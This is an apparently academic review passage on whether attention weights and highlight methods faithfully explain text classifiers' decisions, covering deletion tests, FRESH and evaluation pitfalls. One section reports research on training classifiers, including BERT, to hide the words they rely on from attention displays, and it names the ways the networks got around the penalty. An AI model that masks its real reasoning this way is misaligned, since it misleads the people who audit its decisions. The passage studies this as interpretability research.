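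One study tested nine ways of explaining attention models on nine datasets. Raw attention was among the worst, and multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the errors. The text classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks with softmax attention, while the transformers answered questions about images. Attention weights can't be negative, so they don't show whether a token supported or opposed the decision.

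Sigmoid scores can't be negative either, but their training contains some information about direction. In IMDB-Pos, for example, the losses should lower the scores of complaints, which occur mostly in unfavourable reviews. Softmax attention trained on the label loss alone has no such pressure, so I expect mean or ranked soft attention to make fewer errors of direction. However, the losses tie the scores to the true labels, not to how the classifier uses each vector. The pressure also isn't always enough, since Rei and Søgaard's positive detector gave "disappointing" a high score despite the maximum loss.

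### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately trained classifiers to hide the words they relied on. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the loss:

−λ log(1 − total attention on forbidden words).

The penalty is 0 when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. The constant λ sets its strength.

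In one task, the classifiers had to distinguish physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the classifiers to use words such as "she" and "Mr." as clues. An LSTM with softmax attention was 96.4% accurate and gave these words 50.3% of its attention. With the penalty on attention to these words, accuracy was still 96.4%, but the words received 0.08% of the attention. Removing the gender clues lowered accuracy to 93.3%, so a classifier that had stopped using them should have become less accurate.

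BERT could also classify text using words that received almost no attention. The researchers attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film-review sentence and penalised attention to the review. BERT's average attention to the review fell from 59% to less than 0.001%, but its accuracy stayed near 91%. On the same task, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, so models don't always stay accurate under this penalty.

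Three graduate students then reviewed the highlighted biographies. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and none with the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three participants are very few, but their near-unanimity shows how convincing the highlights could be.

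Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the networks got around the penalty. The LSTM moved information to neighbouring positions. On a task where pronouns determined the label, it remained more than 99% accurate even when the researchers set the pronouns' attention to exactly zero. A network without context couldn't move information, so it made the pronouns' vectors longer, which let a tiny weight have a large effect. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when the pronouns had zero weight.

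A sigmoid layer doesn't prevent either workaround. RoBERTa and Longformer rescale their final vectors to roughly similar lengths, which should limit the use of long vectors, but self-attention makes it easy to move information between tokens.

Like the penalty, the ranked loss pushes most scores towards 0 while the label loss rewards accuracy. Nobody designed it to conceal anything, but a network could satisfy both losses by moving information to the high-scoring positions instead of relying on fewer words. Marking fewer tokens is therefore no evidence that the decision depends on fewer words. Moving information this way could also explain the comma's high score in the *Jack Frost* sentence, though a failure to learn would look the same.

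### Making attention more faithful

If the main problem is that each token's vector mixes in context from other words, one remedy is to keep the vector closer to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried this with LSTMs and softmax attention. One version, called tying, adds a penalty for the squared distance between a token's contextual vector and its original word vector. Another version trains the network to predict masked words as well as the label, so it has to preserve information about individual words.

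They then replaced the trained attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. The table shows the results for film reviews with one of their two attention formulas. A larger loss means that the decision depends more on the weights.

| Training | F1 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Masked-word prediction | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
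| Tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |

Tying made the weights far more important and lowered F1 by about one point. It also brought the probability from the average token's vector closer to 0.5, from 0.63 to 0.53, so neutral words by themselves predicted the label less strongly.

These results are encouraging but don't quite establish faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder describe faithful attention as attention to the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. Their experiments show that the weights matter, but not that each heavily weighted vector represents the word at its position. They concede that most of their datasets lack human highlights and that their methods aren't foolproof.

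The effect may also be weaker in deep networks. In preliminary tests on the same film reviews, the drop from shuffling was 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With three layers and tying, it was still 21.3. RoBERTa has twelve layers, so a soft attention classifier built on it probably needs a remedy like tying more than a one-layer LSTM does. Tying could be added to the classifier's training loss without changing the sigmoid scores, but keeping vectors close to individual words might remove context the classifier needs, such as the "not" in "not funny".

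Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the contextual vectors alone and add a score r_i for each word, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The document vector becomes

c = Σ a_i r_i t_i.

A word that is usually irrelevant can therefore have a small effect even if its contextual vector gets a large weight. With BERT, the simplest version reduced the share of tokens that had to be deleted in order of attention from 59% to 46%. When tokens were ranked by attention × gradient, the share fell from 52% to 29%. The classifiers' F1 hardly changed.

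The larger improvement with gradients makes sense because the gradient with respect to a_i includes r_i, while the attention weight doesn't. Plain attention sometimes became worse at identifying the most important token. In LSTMs, for example, deleting the token with the most attention changed 6.2% of decisions without word scores and 4.8% with them. Someone who adds word scores to a soft attention layer should therefore include them in the displayed importance, and the 0.5 threshold would no longer have its original meaning.

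Training attention on human highlights can also make it more faithful. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM's attention to match the words that annotators had marked as expressing one person's sentiment towards another person or thing. To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the prediction, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from the highest attention down, to reach it. They report that ordinary attention was not faithful, but that training it on a small number of concise highlights was enough to make it faithful and raise performance by 4 to 8 points.

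Here plausibility and faithfulness improved together, probably because the highlighted words determined the label and the network learned to use them. Training on highlights can't guarantee that both improve. If a dataset contains an easier clue, such as "frost", the network can match the highlights with its attention and still predict the label from the clue.

### Moving attention in language models

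Most of this debate took place in 2019 and 2020 and concerned small classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help language models retain earlier context because these tokens receive attention. They added a constant to the tokens' attention values in every layer, before the softmax, then checked that attention to them had increased.

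At a distance of five tokens, it had risen by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant improvement. The larger Llama model did worse, but that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero.

The check on attention improves on studies that only compare rankings, but the result is weaker than it looks. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also report the outcome as "degradation", which they define elsewhere as the decline in attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the experiment measured the models' predictions.

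Another of their experiments doesn't support their conclusion. They asked models to recall one of four made-up names. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. They present this as the opposite of what one would expect from the models' attention. But OPT's attention declined more slowly with distance, so one would expect it to have better recall if attention did matter.

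Their results also apply only partly to soft attention. In a language model, information can reach the output through many layers, so raising attention in one place may not change the output. In Rei and Søgaard's design, everything passes through one weighted average, so changing the weights changes the document vector unless the token vectors are alike or the changes cancel out. A null result in a soft attention layer would therefore be stronger evidence about its vectors than the same result in a language model.

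The study's most useful comparison is between giving existing tokens more attention and adding new ones. Inserting commas where clauses might end hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. The random words also went into random places, which may explain some of the difference. Dangal and Shakya think a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector there from the surrounding context, whereas extra attention only increases the weight of existing vectors.

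## Testing whether the marked tokens drove the decision

The most direct way to find out whether a decision depended on certain tokens is to remove them and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues include two measures of this kind in their ERASER benchmark. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for the full text x, and let R be the marked tokens:

- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)
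- sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Both measures use the label the classifier predicted for the full text, even if it would give a shortened text a different label. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier loses confidence without the marked tokens. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the marked tokens alone preserve the original confidence. Either value can be negative if shortening the text makes the classifier more confident.

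Suppose a film review has 200 tokens, ten of which are complaints. A simple classifier starts with a score of 0 and adds 0.3 for each complaint, and a sigmoid turns the score into the probability that the review is negative. This probability is 0.95 for the full review and 0.50 for a text without complaints. A method marks 20 tokens, including six of the complaints. Removing the marked tokens lowers the probability to 0.77, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18. Keeping only the marked tokens lowers it to 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09.

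### Why marking nearly everything does well

The table adds two other selections from the same review.

| Marked tokens | Complaints among them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, chosen well | 6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 190, chosen badly | 9 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 20, chosen at random | 1 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The method that marks 190 tokens, or 95% of the review, does best on both measures, but its marks don't show where the complaints are, since 190 random tokens would include 9.5 complaints on average. It scores well because removing 95% of a text leaves little to support any label, and keeping 95% changes almost nothing. Weighted soft attention marks nearly every token, so it would probably do well on both measures too.

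A fair comparison uses the same number of tokens for every method, including random selection. Here, the 20 well-chosen tokens clearly beat 20 random ones on both measures.

The random selection is needed because removing any words can hurt a classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras included random selections of the same size as those chosen by attention in the masking tests of their 2021 preprint. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores as percentages.

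| Texts | Share masked | Nothing masked | Random tokens | Highest attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 90.7 | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| News articles | 20% | 92.7 | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| Medical abstracts | 10% | 80.6 | 76.3 | 46.0 |
| Passages with questions | 20% | 75.9 | 60.0 | 36.8 |

On the passages with questions, random masking alone lowered F1 by 16 points. Without the random baseline, a researcher could mistake a drop of that size for evidence that a method had found the important words. Attention did much better than random selection on all four datasets, so it contained information about which words mattered.

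### Testing several shares

The result can also depend on the share of tokens a researcher chooses, so DeYoung and colleagues average their measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They applied several ways of ranking tokens to one classifier of film reviews, an LSTM with attention on top of BERT. The agreement column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is similar to average precision.

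| Ranking | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with human highlights only slightly better than random scores did, but it was the best method on both deletion measures. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with the highlights would have picked attention instead.

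For reports of medical trials, which average 4,761 tokens, DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler LSTM. Its attention scores had a comprehensiveness of −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random scores. This is weak evidence against attention on long documents, because the classifier had an F1 of only 0.43.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also compares methods with the same number of tokens changed, but counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the probability. Probabilities can be misleading when a classifier is very confident. In the 200-token review, removing the first complaint lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing the last lowers it by 0.07, although each lowers x by 0.3. Recording x as well as the probability avoids this problem.

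### Random scores that beat real explanations

Some newer tests use the scores to decide how much text to remove. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score and replace the other tokens' vectors with zeros. A method that assigns high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which makes over-marking harder to notice.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how much the number of words kept can affect sufficiency scores. On film reviews classified by Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on a version of sufficiency where higher is better. Six established methods, including attention and gradients, kept 8 to 21 words and got between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

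Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the average score equal to a chosen share. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers their average from 0.60 to 0.45. Weighted soft attention uses the same operation inside the classifier, but with a fixed power. Huang and Chan then compared the methods at 19 shares from 5% to 95%, using 15 random samples for each text and share.

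With the share controlled, random scores had the worst average sufficiency over five datasets for both Llama and a Mistral model. On film reviews, attention scored 0.603 against 0.551 for random with one model, and 0.495 against 0.401 with the other. Removing high-scoring words gave less clear results. Attention was slightly better than random on full film reviews but worse on single sentences from reviews.

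Most methods beat random scores only when the share was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods ranked the top words badly. Either way, results at small shares matter most for ranked soft attention, because it marks few tokens. A good result averaged over all shares doesn't justify a display that shows only the top 10%.

### Comparing classifiers that use different amounts of evidence

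Marking an equal share of words makes it fair to compare rankings for one classifier. It may not be fair across weighted, mean and top-k soft attention, because these are separately trained classifiers that may rely on different numbers of words.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two linear models that have four inputs, all equal to 1. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the first model's output, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the second's. If an explanation ranks the inputs perfectly for both models, removing them from most to least important lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The explanations are equally faithful, but comprehensiveness is higher for the model that relies mostly on one input.

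Top-k training could have this effect by making a classifier depend on fewer words, which would raise comprehensiveness at small shares even if the scores ranked the words no better. Relying on fewer words may be desirable, but it is a property of the classifier rather than of its highlights.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the removal orders that give the highest and lowest possible averages for each model and text. They then rescale the result so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Both linear models get a comprehensiveness of 1 after rescaling. The correction can be large for real classifiers, since the highest possible value averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset.

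Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so they also propose a search that keeps the few best partial orders at each step. With five partial orders, a 686-word review would still need about 2.4 million runs of the classifier. In the set with the longest texts that Edin and colleagues used, the median length was 132 words.

### When the two measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank two highlights in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "superb and never boring" a 0.95 probability of being favourable, and a method can mark only one word.

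| Marked word | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| never | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

"Superb" is almost enough by itself to produce the label, but "never boring" can replace it. "Never" means little alone, though without it "boring" counts against the film.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that neither measure is the correct one in general. People can use a highlight to show that the decision depends on the marked words, or that those words are enough to support it, so the right test depends on the intended use. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The law and the purpose of the notice help determine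 what a reason has to show.

An engineer who suspects that a film classifier relies on "frost" needs comprehensiveness, which tests whether the decision changes when the word is removed. Sufficiency is more relevant to a moderator who reads only the highlights and wants to know whether they support the label. Researchers should decide which claim they are testing before they see the results.

### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

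Keeping 10% of a 686-word review leaves about 69 disconnected words, so the classifier may lose confidence because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Comparing the result with the same number of random words helps because both texts are equally short, but some selections damage grammar more than others.

To examine what sufficiency captures in these conditions, Kamp and colleagues trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, including film-review sentences, hate speech and arguments, and measured the sufficiency of human highlights. BERT was generally less confident with the highlights alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT was generally more confident.

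Kamp and colleagues found that texts with good sufficiency were no easier to classify, and sometimes harder, contrary to what they expected. They compared the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency to the tenth with the best, using models whose attention they had trained to match the highlights. On the task where this training helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the worst tenth than on the best. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction rather than how informative the highlights are.

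Part of this result may come from how sufficiency is calculated. The paper's worked example uses the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. Sufficiency can't exceed that probability, so its maximum is 0.05 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, and 0.95 when it gives 0.95. Texts the classifier labels correctly would then tend to have higher, and therefore worse, sufficiency even with random highlights. DeYoung and colleagues' version should have less of this problem because it uses the predicted label, whose probability is at least 0.5 when there are two labels.

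The study also tested whether sufficiency predicts how much training on highlights helps. Training attention to match the highlights raised average F1 on 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. These gains did not correlate significantly with sufficiency, but the analysis across datasets had only six independent tasks, so it could have detected only a very strong correlation.

Masking words instead of deleting them may bring the input closer to what models such as RoBERTa were originally trained on, since that training text included mask tokens. Kamp and colleagues found similar sufficiency with both methods. But a text with 90% of its words masked is still unusual. Developers could add partly masked texts to the classifier's training data, but they would then be testing a different classifier from one trained only on whole texts.

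### Letting the classifier see only the selection

Jain and colleagues avoid deletion tests with a method called FRESH, which makes the decision depend on the selected tokens by construction:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score the tokens, for example by the attention they receive from the classification token.
2. Keep the highest-scoring k% of each text, either as separate tokens or as one unbroken passage.
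3. Train a new classifier that sees only the text kept in step 2, and use it for all predictions.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful, so they could be soft attention scores. The table shows F1 for FRESH with separate tokens chosen by attention, and for Lei and colleagues' method, which trains the selector and the classifier together.

| Texts | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
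|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Medical abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Passages with questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

FRESH lost only one point on full film reviews but nine on single sentences, where 20% of the text is three or four words. It also varied less between runs than Lei and colleagues' method, whose F1 on the film-review sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. That method also tended to select the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to impose a fixed length on its selections.

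High accuracy on selected text doesn't show that the selection contains the best evidence. Human readers shown a random unbroken passage from a film review guessed the label correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for a passage selected by FRESH. When the selections were separate words instead of passages, the figures were 65% and 87%. Long reviews often contain enough evidence for even a random passage to reveal the label. A developer should therefore also train a classifier on random selections of the same length for comparison.

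FRESH does guarantee that the new classifier's input excludes any word outside the selection, such as "frost" if it wasn't selected. This holds only if the new classifier receives the selected words themselves, because Longformer's vectors for those words could still contain information about "frost".

But FRESH can't explain why step 1 selected those words or how the new classifier used them, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the selected words may have had no effect. The guarantee also means very little if the selection contains 95% of the text. And it applies only to the new classifier, so FRESH can't explain the decisions of a soft attention classifier that is already in use. Chrysostomou and Aletras gave this reason for testing selections on the original model instead.

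The selection can also carry information about words outside it. Step 1 uses the full text, so a selector could pick commas when it detects a negative review and full stops when it detects a positive one. The new classifier could then predict the label from the punctuation. Its prediction would depend on the selected tokens, but they wouldn't show readers why the review was negative. Human readers reached 87% accuracy, which suggests that FRESH's selections mostly contained real evidence, since readers couldn't have known such a code.

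### Selections that are good enough to predict the label

Even without such a code, a selection that predicts the label well can be incomplete. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that train a selector to make the label as predictable as possible. Formally, these methods maximise the mutual information between the selection and the label, which measures how much knowing the selection reduces uncertainty about the label.

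Liu and colleagues took the words that people had highlighted in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the rest of the same review, and gave the result to a trained classifier. Accuracy rose with the share of highlighted words they kept, but more slowly above about 60%. A selector trained for accuracy therefore gains little from finding the remaining evidence.

Good sufficiency doesn't show that a selection is complete or free of irrelevant words. A selection that misses some evidence can still score well because pieces of evidence often repeat one another, and because the sigmoid flattens as the probability approaches 1. In the 200-token review, going from no complaints to four raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.77, while going from six to ten raises it only from 0.86 to 0.95.

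Liu and colleagues instead train the selector to choose words for which the classifier's encoder produces a long vector. They reason that networks respond strongly to features they have learned and weakly to noise. With about 15% of the words selected, the F1 score for agreement with human highlights rose from 66.5% to 72.7% for comments on a beer's appearance, and from 35.6% to 39.8% for comments on a hotel's cleanliness. Combining both goals raised the scores further, to 75.2% and 40.4%.

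These figures measure plausibility. A long vector shows that the network responded strongly to the selection, but not that the response pushed the decision towards the predicted label. The approach may well find more complete evidence, but a deletion test or a separate classifier would still be needed to establish what the decision depended on.

### A test plan for weighted, mean and top-k soft attention

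Nobody seems to have run a deletion test on the variants that Bujel compared. Film reviews are the best place to start because the differences in marked share are large and labelled reviews are plentiful. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train each variant from five random starts, with the same data and stopping rule. Include ranked soft attention, since it marks the fewest tokens.
2. Test on new reviews to which the classifier gives the positive label. The scores represent evidence for that label, so removing high-scoring words from a review with the negative label should make the classifier more confident, not less.
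3. Rank the words by score, breaking ties at random. Mask the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and record both the probability and the value before the final sigmoid. Then do the same while keeping only those words.
4. Repeat step 3 with at least ten random selections per review. Include some made of unbroken passages, because these preserve more meaning than scattered words.
5. Rank the words again by how much masking each one alone changes the prediction. Report how far each variant gets from the random result towards the result of this ranking, which gives a rough correction for differences between the classifiers.
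6. Repeat the test with deletion instead of masking, and accept only conclusions that hold for both.
7. Set the attention weights of the same words to zero without changing the text. If this has a larger effect than masking the words, their vectors probably contained information from other words. If it has a smaller effect, the words probably influenced the decision through other positions.

The deletion test doesn't need human highlights, so the researcher can run it on more than the 300 annotated test reviews. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reviews, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.016 with 150 reviews and 0.004 with 2,000.

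To test the marks as readers see them, the researcher should also mask all words scoring above 0.5 and compare the result with that of masking the same number of random words.

A planted clue would provide a check without shortening the texts. The researcher could add a rare, neutral word to most of the favourable training reviews and a few of the others, then replace it with another rare word in the test reviews. Wherever this changes the predicted label, the decision depended on the clue, and a faithful display should mark it. How often a method marks the clue should again be compared with the share of all words it marks, since a method that marks 90% of words will mark the clue nine times in ten by chance. An obvious clue is easier to find than praise spread over a review, so passing this test would be necessary but not enough to show that the marked words explain the decision.

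If mean or top-k soft attention beats random selection at 10% and weighted soft attention doesn't, the added losses have probably made the scores more faithful as well as sparser. If none of the three beats random selection but the ranking from step 5 does, the decision depends on identifiable words that don't get high attention scores. If that ranking fails too, the researcher should try masking groups of words before concluding that the evidence is too spread out for a short highlight, because removing one complaint from a review with ten may change almost nothing.
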